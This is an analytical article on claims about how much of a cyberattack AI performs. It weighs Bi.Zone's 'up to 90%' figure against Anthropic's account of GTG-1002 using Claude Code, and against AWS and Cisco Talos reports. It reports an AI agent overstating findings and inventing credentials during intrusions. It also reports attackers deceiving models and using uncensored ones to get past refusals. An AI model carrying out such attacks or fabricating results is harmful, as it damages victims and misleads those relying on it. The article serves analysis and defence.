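# Bi.Zone's January 2026 claim that hackers tried to make AI perform up to 90% of an attack

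## What did Bi.Zone say about AI in cyberattacks?

In January 2026, Oleg Skulkin, head of threat intelligence at the Russian cybersecurity company Bi.Zone, told the news agency TASS that hackers had tried to make AI perform up to 90% of the work in some cyberattacks. He added that the AI mainly filled gaps in the attackers' own knowledge and left traces that were easy to detect.

The exact day of the statement and its Russian wording are unknown. Any interpretation therefore relies on a paraphrase, which is a real limitation because the claim's meaning depends heavily on words like "tried" and "up to". It is also unknown whether Skulkin was describing attacks that Bi.Zone had investigated or attacks reported by others.

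The second possibility is plausible. Two months earlier, the American AI company Anthropic had said that its model Claude automated 80–90% of a Chinese espionage campaign. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) and many other outlets repeated the figure. Skulkin may have been referring to that campaign, but he may just as well have meant something in Bi.Zone's own files. The two numbers are close, but nothing else is known to connect them.

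### Models, agents and operators

The AI in stories like this one is usually a large language model ("model" for short), a system that is trained on huge amounts of text and can write prose and code on request. A model by itself only produces text. Someone who asks it for a script that lists every computer on a network still has to run the script, read the output and work out what to do next.

An AI agent takes over some of that. It is a model connected to software tools, so it can repeatedly run a command, read the result and choose the next step. Much of the difference between an agent and a bare model lies in the software around the model. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an Anthropic analysis of real misuse, describes how such software lets a model chain one part of an attack to the next. The operator, the person who directs the attack and the tools used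 in it, is busy at every step with a bare model but might check on an agent every hour or so.

An attack is AI-assisted if AI did any part of the work, even if it only fixed the grammar in a phishing email. In an autonomous attack, AI does all the work, and no human chooses or corrects its steps. An attack in which AI did 90% of the work would be close to autonomous but still AI-assisted.

Skulkin's remark about gaps in knowledge seems to describe much less automation than the claim that AI did up to 90% of an attack. In an older study for the Russian security company Positive Technologies, Roman Reznikov sorted the uses of AI in cyberattacks by how much of the process they automate, and put help for a novice planning an attack on the lowest level. The remark and the figure could both be right if the attackers didn't know much, since a beginner has to ask a model for nearly everything, while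 a skilled intruder might ask for one awkward function and write the rest. The 90% would then partly measure how little the operator could do alone, which would make it much less frightening. This is a guess about what Skulkin meant.

### The stages of an intrusion

Expressing AI's share of "the work" as a percentage treats an attack as a process with parts, as security specialists do. Their common reference is MITRE ATT&CK, which Guru and colleagues describe as a database of the tactics and techniques that attackers use. Real attacks skip stages, repeat them and run several at once, but an ordinary intrusion into a company's network goes roughly as follows.

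An attack starts with reconnaissance. The operator collects the company's internet addresses, the software on its public servers, and the names and email addresses of its staff. Most of this work is tedious, and attackers were automating it long before language models existed. The operator then prepares by renting servers, registering a web address that resembles a real one, and writing or buying malicious software. One of the rented servers is typically the command server, which the attackers use to control infected computers and often to store their tools.

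The operator then has to get in, usually through a phishing email, a stolen password, or a flaw in software the company has not yet patched. This tends to give access to one ordinary employee's computer, which is rarely the target. So the operator sets up access that will survive a restart, looks for passwords in memory and in files, and tries to gain administrator rights. With those rights, the operator can map the internal network and move from machine to machine towards the file servers, the mail system or the backups.

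The last stage of an attack depends on the motive. Spies copy documents out of the network, slowly if they are careful. Extortionists also copy them, then encrypt the originals. Hacktivists, who attack for a political cause, may wipe everything and boast about it. Throughout the attack, the operator also tries to avoid notice, for example by deleting logs or obfuscating code, which means making it hard to read so that analysts and security software don't recognise it.

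These stages require very different amounts of labour and judgement. Scanning ten thousand addresses takes a lot of labour. Deciding which server holds the payroll and when to access it may need only a minute's work, but it requires judgement.

Bi.Zone had already linked one of the stages, reconnaissance, to AI. In February 2025, *Количество разведывательных хакерских атак на сайты в России из-за ИИ выросло*, an article on the Russian technology site www1.ru, reported the company's figures showing that reconnaissance had risen from 6.8% to 22% of attacks on Russian companies' web resources in the second half of 2024. Bi.Zone's experts attributed the rise to AI tools that let people carry out reconnaissance without deep technical knowledge. Skulkin gave TASS a similar explanation a year later.

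A security company can measure the share of reconnaissance in web attacks, but Bi.Zone offered AI as an explanation for what it measured. The percentages would look the same if attackers had started running more old-fashioned scanners. It is unclear whether Skulkin's 90% is closer to a measurement or an interpretation.

### Trying and doing

Skulkin claimed that hackers tried to make AI perform up to 90% of an attack. This would be true even if the AI failed to do so, for example because the model refused, wrote code that didn't run, or spent an hour attacking the wrong machine until the operator gave up and finished by hand. A summary that leaves out "tried" turns a claim about what attackers wanted AI to do into one about what AI can do.

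An AI can also do most of the work in an attack that fails. Anthropic's figure concerned the work Claude had done, but the attackers succeeded only "in a small number of cases" among the roughly 30 targets in that campaign, according to the company's account in Bloomberg Government's *Why Are Cyberattacks on the Rise?* (2026).

"Up to 90%" gives only the maximum. The claim would be true if hackers tried to have AI perform 90% of one attack and 5% of fifty others, or 90% of all fifty-one.

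Bi.Zone's claim is about what hackers tried to make AI do, which is hard to establish without seeing their requests to the model. Those requests are in the operator's chat history and in the logs of the company that runs the model. Anthropic could read such logs for Claude, but investigators working for a victim normally can't. They have files on a disk, log entries and records of network connections, which sometimes let them tell that a model wrote a particular script. They would find it much harder to tell from the same evidence that the operator had hoped the model would also handle the other stages.

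Investigators can learn more about attackers' intentions in two other ways. If they reach the command server, they may find instructions to a model or the records of an agent's session. They can also read what attackers tell each other. For its June 2026 study *Dark AI*, Bi.Zone analysed more than 7,400 posts about AI on underground sites and concluded that full automation of attacks was still out of reach. Such posts are decent evidence of what people want from AI, but weaker evidence of what anyone has attempted against a real target, since people on criminal forums exaggerate and some of them are selling something.

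### Bi.Zone and TASS as sources

Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, founded Bi.Zone in 2016. The company sells security products and services to organisations. In September 2025 it bought the antivirus maker NANO Security, gaining its own antivirus engine and a way into the retail market, www1.ru reported. The site's July 2025 coverage links Bi.Zone to two programmes that reward outside hackers for finding flaws, one for Sberbank's online platform for businesses and one for ten of the Russian government's key digital systems. Bi.Zone is therefore close to institutions that a serious attacker of Russia would target.

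Bi.Zone lists Skulkin as head of its threat intelligence unit. He presented its survey of threats to Russian organisations with Dmitry Kupin, who leads the research on threats and malicious code. According to Bi.Zone's *Threat Zone 2025* (2025), the unit tracks more than 100 clusters of activity, which are sets of intrusions that look like the work of the same people. Bi.Zone gives each cluster an animal name, such as Core Werewolf or Feral Wolf. Skulkin was therefore in a position to know about AI in attacks on Russian companies, probably a better one than most Western researchers, who have had little access to Russian victims since many Western security firms left the country in 2022. His view of attacks elsewhere would depend far more on what others publish.

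He also works for a company that benefits when people worry about hackers. BI.ZONE publishes news of recent attacks on its website under a menu of products and services, which is normal for the industry. A figure like 90% gets attention. The second half of the statement, that AI leaves traces that are easy to detect, is also commercially useful because it suggests that customers who buy detection will get something for their money.

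That doesn't make the statement false, and a vendor has something to lose by inventing things. Its clients employ their own specialists, and rival companies often hold samples from the same attacks, so a false claim about a particular group or piece of malware can be disproved within days. But this deters only false claims that someone else can test. Bi.Zone risked little by saying "up to 90%" without citing a case, because the figure is very hard to refute. Its remark about easy detection was riskier, because a client who later suffered an undetected AI-assisted attack would remember it.

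Security companies also differ in how they describe the threat. On 26 January, TASS's *Positive Technologies predicts future battle between AI hackers, cyberdefenders* (2026) reported the view of Alexey Novikov, managing director of Bi.Zone's competitor Positive Technologies, that defenders were lagging and that many customers still met AI-driven attacks with tools and manual processes not designed for so much automation. That is a gloomier picture than Skulkin's, though Novikov gave no numbers, so the two can't be compared directly. Skulkin could evidently have made a more alarming case and didn't, which is slight evidence of his candour.

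TASS is the Russian state news agency, but its ownership probably matters less for this claim than how it covers the subject. The Novikov article only reports what Novikov said, with no second expert and no question about evidence. TASS's *Around 85% of cyberattacks in 2026 will involve AI* does the same with a forecast by Stanislav Kuznetsov, a deputy chairman of Sberbank's executive board. Such reports are good evidence that an executive made a claim, but they add no evidence that the claim is true.

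Kuznetsov's 85% is also easy to confuse with Skulkin's 90%. Kuznetsov meant the share of all attacks that would involve AI in some way, while Skulkin meant AI's share of the work within a single attack. Both figures could be right, or only one of them.

### What it would take to check the claim

To test Skulkin's statement, an outsider would want to know which group carried out the attacks and whom it attacked, or at least in what industry and when. They would also want to know which model the attackers used, and whether they used it as a chat assistant or as an agent, because a model cannot run anything by itself. It would also help to know whether Bi.Zone had session records, scripts from a server, or only forum discussions, and what was counted to arrive at 90%.

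The known version of the statement includes none of this. In it, Bi.Zone claims only that hackers tried to make AI perform up to 90% of an attack, and adds two general observations. Skulkin may have told TASS more, and a full text with even one named case would considerably change this assessment.

Two months later, Bi.Zone's *Forbidden Hyena hacktivists use AI‑generated scripts against Russian companies* (2026) was more specific. It named the attackers and the kinds of organisation they target. The evidence came from a command server holding scripts clearly written by AI. One script kept the attackers' access to a machine alive, and another installed a remote-control program. Other researchers studying the group could look for the same scripts and dispute Bi.Zone's findings. The article makes a far smaller claim than Skulkin's, since two scripts are much less than 90% of an attack.

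## What does "90% of an attack" measure?

Anyone who says that AI did 90% of an attack must have counted something or guessed at a count. Commands are the easiest to count because computers log them. One could also count the stages that AI finished without help, the hours of human work it replaced, or the decisions it made. These counts can give very different percentages for the same attack.

Suppose a hypothetical attack involves 1,000 commands, six stages and five decisions about whether to continue. An AI agent issues 900 of the commands and completes three of the stages unaided. A person steps in during the other three stages and makes all five decisions. AI's share is then 90% by commands, 50% by stages and 0% by decisions, and a security company could honestly publish any of these figures.

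Counting commands can overstate how much of an attack the AI performed. If an agent checks 800 computers one by one, the log contains 800 commands, but if it starts a program that checks all 800, the log may contain only one. Failed attempts also raise the AI's share, such as when an agent tries fifty wrong passwords or keeps rerunning a broken script.

Counting stages gives less weight to repetition, but it is crude. If the AI does everything in a stage except for one approval, that stage doesn't count toward the AI's share. The result also depends on how the analyst divides the attack, and there is no agreed number of stages.

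Hours of human work come closest to what most people mean by "the work", but using them requires an estimate of how long the attack would have taken without AI. Suppose people spent 15 hours on the invented attack. If a skilled team would otherwise have needed 50 hours, AI replaced 70% of the work. For a beginner who would have needed 300 hours, the figure is 95%. An expert with a good collection of ordinary hacking tools might have needed only 20 hours, in which case AI replaced 25%.

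Decisions matter most for whether an attack is autonomous, but they are the hardest to count. An agent inside a network chooses every few seconds which computer to look at next or which password to try. AI's share of decisions in the invented attack is zero because the example counts only the five that the operator kept. If the agent's choices counted too, AI would have made nearly all the decisions. The count also leaves out how much effort the operator put into each of the five, which could be an hour of careful reading or a single key press.

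### Ninety percent reliable

The share of an attack that AI performs is also different from its success rate. Suppose an attack needs ten steps in a row, and AI gets each one right with probability 0.9. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With twenty steps, it is about 12%. To have a 90% chance of finishing ten steps, the AI would need to get each one right about 99% of the time.

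If a person fixes every step that fails, the attack always succeeds, and the AI still completes nine steps out of ten on average, or 90% of the work. Without the person, about two attacks in three would fail. The AI can therefore do a large share of the work and still depend heavily on a human.

In a real attack, an agent can also retry a failed step. With one independent second attempt at each step, the chance of success per step rises from 90% to 99%, and the chance of finishing all ten steps rises to about 90%. But the agent has to notice that the first attempt failed, and second attempts are often not independent, since a well-defended server is likely to block both for the same reason.

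### The spying campaign of 2025

The best-known figure of this kind is the 80–90% in Anthropic's full report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using Claude Code, its AI programming agent, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts and notifying the organisations affected. It named the group GTG-1002 and concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, a summary of the reactions.

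The roughly 30 targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, put the number at "as many as four" in a press interview recorded in the AI Incident Database, so the attackers got into at most about one target in seven. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, confused targets with breaches when it reported that the hackers had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations.

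The attackers misled Claude about their purpose. They had also built a software framework that assigned tasks to several copies of Claude, tracked what each had found and moved the attack from one phase to the next. Through this framework, Claude could run commands and operate a web browser. It mostly used open-source tools that security testers use every day, such as network scanners and password crackers.

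Anthropic divided the attack into six phases. People did most of the work in the first, choosing a target and starting the framework. In the second, Claude mapped the target's systems almost alone, and it did this for several targets at once. In the third, it looked for flaws and tested whether it could exploit them. In the fourth, it collected passwords and other credentials and used them to spread through the network. In the fifth, it searched databases, copied data and sorted the results by their intelligence value. Claude also documented the operation throughout, which Anthropic counted as the sixth phase and the only fully autonomous one.

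The operators stepped in at the points where the attack became riskier. They approved the move from looking around to breaking in, authorised the use of stolen credentials to go further into a network, and decided which data to take and keep. Anthropic estimated in the shorter announcement on its website that each campaign involved perhaps four to six such decisions.

The full report gives times for two tasks. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring what lay behind it, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. In the other, Claude worked through a database for two to six hours, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results and approving what to steal. Claude therefore accounted for between 86% and 99% of the time spent on each task. Claude's hours are machine time, though,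 and Anthropic gave no figure for how many human hours they replaced.

Claude also frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made things up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic wrote that the attackers therefore had to validate all of its results carefully, and called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Such careful checking is hard to reconcile with an operator who needs only a few minutes per task. Perhaps the checking was quick, or people did much of it where Anthropic couldn't see it.

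### What did the 80–90% count?

According to the full report, Claude executed "approximately 80 to 90 percent of all tactical work independently", and people contributed an estimated 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". These are slightly different claims. "Tactical work" seems to mean the hands-on part of an attack, excluding target selection and approvals. If so, AI's share of the total effort, which includes that supervision, should be a little lower than its share of the tactical work.

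The figure became less precise as it was repeated, and it was given as a percentage of different things, first tactical work, then the campaign and human tasks. On its website, Anthropic wrote that the attackers had used AI to perform 80–90% "of the campaign". PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* notes the difference but says it is unclear whether it is only a rewording. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies the dangers of its own models, spoke of 80–90% of the "human tasks" that an effective attack requires, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*. He was testifying at a congressional hearing on 17 December, listed in House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2025).

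The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning*, published within days of the announcement, also omitted the lower bound and described AI agents executing "up to 90% of the attack". Skulkin's statement to TASS two months later was very close to this, but the known version of it names no campaign.

Anthropic inferred the 80–90% figure from the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity, but didn't publish a calculation. At the peak, the attackers' software sent Claude thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first gave the rate as thousands per second in its web announcement and corrected it the next day. Claude was also taking in far more data than it wrote out, which suggests that it was analysing stolen files rather than writing explanations for a person to read.

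This traffic is good evidence that nobody was typing instructions one at a time, but much weaker evidence for a particular percentage. It would fit 75% or 95% about equally well, depending on what one counts. Some of the automation also came from the framework, which people wrote and which controlled when many of those requests were sent.

A bigger problem is that Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude, so it could watch the AI's work directly but had to estimate most of the human work. The attackers must have spent time building the framework and choosing targets, and they probably discussed the results among themselves. There was also evidence that they later handed their access to other teams for longer operations. Leaving any of this out would make AI's share look too large, though leaving out the framework would matter less because the work of building it was spread over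 about 30 targets.

The four counts give different results for this campaign, much as they do for the invented attack. Anthropic published no total for commands, but Claude's share was probably very high. Claude completed one of the six phases entirely by itself and nearly did so in a second. It made none of the four to six critical decisions, though it worked out for itself which credentials opened which systems and which data was valuable. The House Committee on Homeland Security's press release *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) called the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous" in its headline, a description that is probably more accurate than Anthropic's own title.

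A fifth way to get a number near 90% is to count the tactics used. In their June 2026 analysis of misuse, Guru and colleagues found that GTG-1002 had used 30 techniques from 13 of the 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK. That is 93% of the tactics, but it measures only the breadth of the attack. Dozens of the less dangerous users whom Anthropic had banned had a comparable range. The company gave GTG-1002 its maximum risk score of 100 because of how the group had Claude chain the techniques together.

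### The sceptics

Many security specialists were unimpressed by Anthropic's account. Their most common complaint was that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers or details of their tools. Investigators who write up an intrusion usually publish this evidence so that other organisations can look for the same intruders. Murray (2025), who studies computer security at the University of Melbourne, pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that defenders had no way to tell whether the same campaign had hit them too. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reported the same criticism from the security researcher Kevin Beaumont. A consultant called the report "90% Flex 10% Value", as quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*.

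The complaint is fair, but it has little bearing on the percentage. A server address might help a victim confirm an intrusion, but it couldn't show how much of the work Claude had done. Outsiders would need the session logs for that, and Dan Tentler, co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, said he wanted to see them, according to PC Gamer. Anthropic shared information with the authorities, industry partners and some of the affected organisations, so some people outside the company can probably check parts of the story, but the public can't.

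Anthropic estimated how much of the work Claude did, not how often Claude did it well. Tentler also asked why the models should give these attackers what they want 90% of the time when everyone else has to put up with refusals and nonsense, which misreads the estimate as a success rate. Murray, who made the point more carefully, thought Anthropic's claims implied that the attackers had made Claude more reliable than usual. He suggested that Claude's false reports might explain why so few of the intrusions succeeded.

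Murray's explanation fits the arithmetic. If each attack took ten steps and Claude got each one right 82% of the time, about four attacks in thirty would succeed. The number of steps is invented, and some of the targets presumably had good defences. Still, the calculation shows that the attackers could get the results Anthropic reported without an unusually reliable model, as long as it was right fairly often and they had a lot of targets.

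Other critics thought there was nothing new here. Bob Rudis of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence told reporters that AI speeds things up for a tiny fraction of attackers without changing the nature of the threat. Beaumont also said the attackers weren't inventing anything. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* cites researchers who said that AI agents couldn't yet carry out multi-step tasks without human input, and that they weren't much better at automating attacks than hacking tools that had existed for decades.

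Later evidence supports the claim that the techniques were ordinary but weakens the doubts about long tasks. Guru and colleagues effectively conceded the first point and gave more detail on how the group had connected Claude to familiar tools. By July 2026, Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) was reporting that AI did hands-on work inside live intrusions, and that ordinary criminals as well as states were using it this way. The comparison with older tools also overlooks that a scanner can't read a stolen database and pick out what a spy would want.

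Some experts accepted most of the story but objected to the word "autonomous". Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, called the incident "a hybrid model" with AI working under human direction, according to Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. Jeff Sims, a researcher quoted in AI Risk Explorer's *An Inflection Point in AI-Led Cyberattacks*, saw a clear step towards autonomous attacks but noted that humans still controlled the key decisions. He expected machines to take over those decisions soon.

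Mitrokotsa and Sims don't seem to disagree with Anthropic about the facts, since Anthropic's own report lists the approvals that people gave. They stressed those approvals, while Anthropic stressed how much happened between them. The hours of fast, unsupervised activity matter more to a defender who has to respond to an intrusion. For judging whether AI could mount such an attack by itself, the approvals are more relevant, along with how often the operators overruled Claude, which Anthropic didn't report.

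Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. The researcher Daniel Card called the report "a marketing stunt", according to heise online. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a worried US senator that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating him, meaning that AI companies were spreading alarm to get rules that would suit them. Anthropic does have something to gain, since in the same report it advised security teams to start using AI for defence, which it sells. But it also admitted that spies had used its product to break into government agencies, and that the product had made things up during the attacks. A company inventing a story to sell software would probably have left out the fabrications.

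Claude very likely did most of the hands-on work in this campaign. The figure of 80 to 90% is less reliable, because it is an estimate by a company that could see only one side of the operation, and it adds little to saying "most of the work".

### Between assistance and autonomy

Since a percentage depends so much on what one counts, a scale with described levels may be more useful. The scale in Reznikov's study for Positive Technologies has five:

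1. AI helps a novice plan an attack.
2. AI assists with particular stages, by suggesting actions, writing scripts or doing simple things for the attacker.
3. AI automates particular stages.
4. AI automates the full attack.
5. AI automates whole campaigns and finds the targets itself.

Positive Technologies kept these levels in its report on AI threats, *ИИ в 2026* ("AI in 2026"), and judged that fully autonomous attacks were still hypothetical. In experiments under realistic conditions, AI tools only occasionally got further than exploiting flaws in a company's websites, and a person still had to direct them and carry out the stages they couldn't. The report's newest examples date from April 2026, so this judgement applies to the models of that spring and may already be too cautious.

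GTG-1002's campaign belongs somewhere above the third level. Claude automated several stages and the framework joined them, but people still approved the important steps. Whether it reached the fourth level depends on how strictly one reads the definition. Reznikov's study titles that level "Full automation of an attack", but the text beneath describes tools that would eventually cover "most of the attack", which 80–90% would satisfy. The campaign did not reach the fifth level, because the operators picked the targets.

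Positive Technologies also estimated how widely AI had spread across the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK. By 2026, criminals had used AI in at least one real attack for 10% of the techniques, up from 5% in 2024. Researchers had shown that AI could be used for another 26%. The company thought that AI might eventually be useful in 62% of techniques. These figures are compatible with Skulkin's because an attack needs only a small selection of the known techniques, so AI could do nearly all the work in one intrusion even if criminals had never used it for most techniques.

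"Up to 90%" could refer to the second or third level of the scale, depending on what Skulkin was measuring. If he meant that AI agents ran nearly everything between a few human approvals, he was describing the upper end of the third level, much like the Chinese campaign. If he meant that AI wrote 90% of the commands, the attacks could belong on the second. Klein told CyberScoop that in March 2025 attackers were still copying and pasting from their conversations with a chatbot. An attacker working that way could have AI write 90% of the commands but would still have to run them all by hand.

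## Can AI make up for what an attacker does not know?

A model can save an attacker time on a familiar task, do something the attacker can't do, or explain a result the attacker doesn't understand. An attacker who only wants to save time has no gap in their knowledge, so Skulkin's remark to TASS about filling gaps must refer to the other two uses.

An intruder in a company's network may want to know who has administrator rights. An expert could write a script to find out in twenty minutes, and a model saves most of that time. A beginner might never manage to write it, so the model gives them an ability they lacked. If the script lists 400 accounts, most of them unused for years, the expert knows which ones matter, but the beginner has to ask the model.

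An investigator who finds the script can't easily tell which of the two people asked for it. So even good evidence that a model wrote an attacker's code doesn't show that the attacker lacked the knowledge to write it.

AI can do things that its user can't. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview, a model with restricted access, to find flaws that would let them run code on someone else's computer. They left it working overnight, and by morning it had written a complete, working exploit, which is code that takes advantage of such a flaw.

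*The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) describes how an AI assistant helped a player in one of these contests, often called CTFs, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find a hidden piece of text. The player ran into an unfamiliar restriction on the code they could use. The assistant explained what type of restriction it was and pointed to a suitable technique, and the player carried on with a problem that would probably have defeated an occasional competitor.

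An attacker doesn't need explanations while everything works. But a lot goes wrong in a real network, and then either the attacker or the AI has to work out why.

### What criminals wanted and what they got

Bi.Zone's June 2026 study looks at what people on underground forums wanted from AI and how well it worked. More than 77% of the 7,400 posts were about the restrictions on public models, which refuse many criminal requests, though attackers often get round the refusals. Another 22% were about uncensored models, which are altered or trained not to refuse. Only about 1%, or some 75 posts, were about using AI throughout an attack.

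So if many hackers were trying to have AI carry out 90% of an attack, few were discussing it there. That is weak evidence against the claim, because people with a working system have good reason to keep quiet about it.

Discussion of the restrictions surged between December 2025 and January 2026, which Bi.Zone attributed to the release of several new models, including Gemini 3, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Skulkin therefore spoke to TASS when the forums were unusually busy with people trying out new models, which may be part of why he talked about what hackers had *tried* to do.

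The code attackers got public models to write usually contained errors and didn't run, although a skilled person could assemble working code from the fragments. About 30% of the uncensored models on offer were modified public ones, and the rest were open-source models trained further to produce malicious content. Some were free and others cost between $6 and $990 a month.

Bi.Zone tested the most popular uncensored models, and none produced a tool that was ready to use. The best scripts had a sound design, but essential parts were broken or only half worked. The worst didn't run. Skulkin concluded that these models could help experienced attackers speed up routine development but "cannot compensate for the lack of technical expertise among novice attackers". Bi.Zone doesn't say in its announcement how many models it tested or what it asked them to write, so it is hard to know how demanding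 the tests were.

Bi.Zone also looked at systems that forum sellers advertised for automating a whole attack. Most were based on open-source platforms for penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Bi.Zone accepted that such platforms could automate the cycle from reconnaissance to work inside a network and could write a step-by-step plan, though not always a workable one. But an operator had to interpret the output and move the attack on to each new phase by hand. If the operator didn't know enough to do that, the attack was likely to fail.

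This finding is more useful than the model tests because it shows where missing knowledge hinders an attacker. A beginner can get a plan and even the code, but may not be able to tell from the output whether a step worked.

In November 2026 the Russian security company Red Security reported that a third of AI advertisements on underground forums offered ready-made services, according to the technology site CNews. Sellers had previously offered mostly scattered prompts and instructions. A beginner who buys a service also gets some of the seller's knowledge, which could make up for what a model alone does not provide. But the advertisements don't prove that the services work, and Bi.Zone had found that malware advertised as AI-made often looked complex but did little. Some sellers were using human authorship as a selling point.

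### Do Skulkin's two remarks conflict?

In January Skulkin told TASS that AI mainly filled gaps in attackers' knowledge, and in June he said that uncensored models couldn't make up for a novice's lack of expertise. The simplest way to reconcile these statements is that in January he was describing what attackers used AI for, and in June how well it worked.

He may also have had different attackers in mind. If an intruder knows Windows networks well but has never programmed in Go, a model can fill that gap, because the intruder will notice if the program does the wrong thing. Someone who knows nothing about networks won't notice. Both remarks could therefore be true, since AI could supply a missing skill but still be bad at replacing an education.

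The June remark also covered only uncensored models, while the attackers Skulkin described in January may have been using ordinary commercial ones. Bi.Zone made a broader claim when it wrote that even the most advanced models couldn't compensate for a lack of technical skill. It has less evidence for that claim, because it published no test of the leading models working as agents.

These claims probably don't contradict each other. But Bi.Zone says AI works worst for beginners, so if the attackers who hand AI 90% of an attack are mostly beginners, many of their attempts would have failed partway through.

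### An unskilled attacker with hundreds of victims

An attack that breaks down partway through matters less to an attacker with plenty of other targets. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group, probably motivated by money, who broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. The campaign ran from 11 January to 18 February, so it was under way in the month Skulkin spoke to TASS. Amazon rated the attacker's own technical ability as low to medium.

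A firewall controls the traffic between a network and the internet. The attacker scanned for FortiGate firewalls whose management pages were open to the internet and tried commonly reused passwords on them, without exploiting any flaw in the product. Each compromised firewall held a configuration file containing more passwords and a map of the network behind it, and the attacker used scripts written with AI's help to decrypt and sort these files. The attacker then entered some of the internal networks, copied complete databases of login details and targeted the backup servers, which is a common preparation for extortion.

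Amazon could see how AI had contributed because the attacker had left attack plans, source code and victims' data unencrypted on a publicly accessible server. The attacker used at least two commercial models, one to write most of the tools and plans and the other for advice when stuck inside a particular network. The attacker once submitted a victim's entire internal layout, including working passwords, and asked for a step-by-step plan to reach more machines. So much custom software would normally have suggested a well-funded development team.

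The plans contained technically accurate commands, but the attacker struggled whenever a network differed from what the plan assumed. AWS found that the attacker couldn't debug a failed exploit, adapt it or compile a custom one. The attacker's notes recorded repeated failures on servers where the flaw had already been fixed or the exploit didn't match the software. The attacker usually gave up on well-defended networks and moved on to easier ones.

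This is very close to the breakdown Bi.Zone described, and the attacker still did a lot of damage. The attacker had hundreds of firewalls to choose from, so it didn't matter much that most of the harder attempts failed. Bi.Zone's finding is therefore more reassuring for a single organisation with decent defences than for organisations as a group.

There were fewer than 600 victims, since some organisations owned several of the firewalls, and Amazon did not say how many internal networks the attacker entered. It is also unclear how much of the campaign depended on AI. Beginners were trying common passwords on exposed login pages long before language models existed. Amazon judged that an operation of this size would previously have needed a much larger and more skilled team. That is plausible, but nobody can know what the attacker would have managed without a model.

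### Other attackers' chat logs

Cisco's threat intelligence group, Talos, published a broader study of the same kind of evidence in August 2026. Talos had collected records that attackers' AI tools left, mainly logs of the attackers' requests to programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Talos's Nick Biasini told Axios for *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* that the attackers had exposed these records online by mistake.

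Talos called the collection significant but gave no total, and it picked its examples to show a range. The sample consists of people careless enough to expose their logs, so it probably contains too few of the best attackers.

One of the least skilled attackers wanted a tool for flooding websites with traffic until they fail. The attacker didn't seem to know much about programming, and the model did all the development. The tool worked, and the attacker appeared to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions that could generate the traffic. But the attacker needed the model for every repair and could give it only basic instructions.

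Another user seemed to be a fairly junior security tester, perhaps doing some legitimate work. Over 64 sessions the model ran more than 500 commands, while the user repeatedly asked how to run the code it had written. In one attempt to break into a website, the model's program tried about 1.9 million passwords, and none worked. Automating the guessing did not help the user choose a more promising attack.

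A French-speaking attacker with somewhat more experience did better. Talos rated this person a novice-to-intermediate programmer but an intermediate operator. With AI, the attacker turned public research on a known flaw into a system for stealing passwords and source code. The target list had 9,180 computers, and the recovered files contained data from 54 of them, or about 0.6%. As in the Amazon case, a low success rate was enough because each additional target took almost no extra effort.

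The most instructive case involves bulk email rather than a break-in. The operator understood the mail business well but had little programming skill, and gave the model instructions as short as "u do it". The model built and ran a platform for checking which of tens of millions of addresses still worked, but it built parts of the platform badly. The digital signatures that help mail providers trust a message failed throughout the recorded period, and the model spent a large share of the sessions repairing its own earlier changes.

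The operator could still tell when something was wrong. One report showed that all 2,050 messages sent had been delivered, and the operator pushed the model to investigate. Anyone who has run a mailing list would find that suspicious, but someone new to bulk email might have accepted it. The knowledge that helped was unrelated to writing code, and AI was most useful to a person who could tell that its results were wrong.

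The users of Hephaestus were at the top of the range. This toolkit could go from reconnaissance to lasting access without human input. Talos found that the toolkit's operators had broken into a series of organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia. Running such a system may take much less skill than building one, and Talos expected private packages of this kind to spread.

Talos concluded that an attacker's skill largely determines what AI can do for them, and most of its cases support that. One case fits less well. A Chinese-speaking operator supplied goals and occasional hints while an AI assistant carried out more than 4,200 actions over two sessions. The assistant found that anyone could watch recordings from a live camera service without an account, but it later failed to take over a server. The operator contributed little knowledge to the work, however much they had.

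Guru and colleagues' analysis of accounts that Anthropic had banned also seems to suggest that AI can make up for some of what an attacker does not know. Across 832 accounts, technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so differences in skill would account for about 8% (0.28 squared) of the variation in the rest of the score. Guru and colleagues also saw more low- and mid-skilled users turning to Claude for live operations as well as for preparation.

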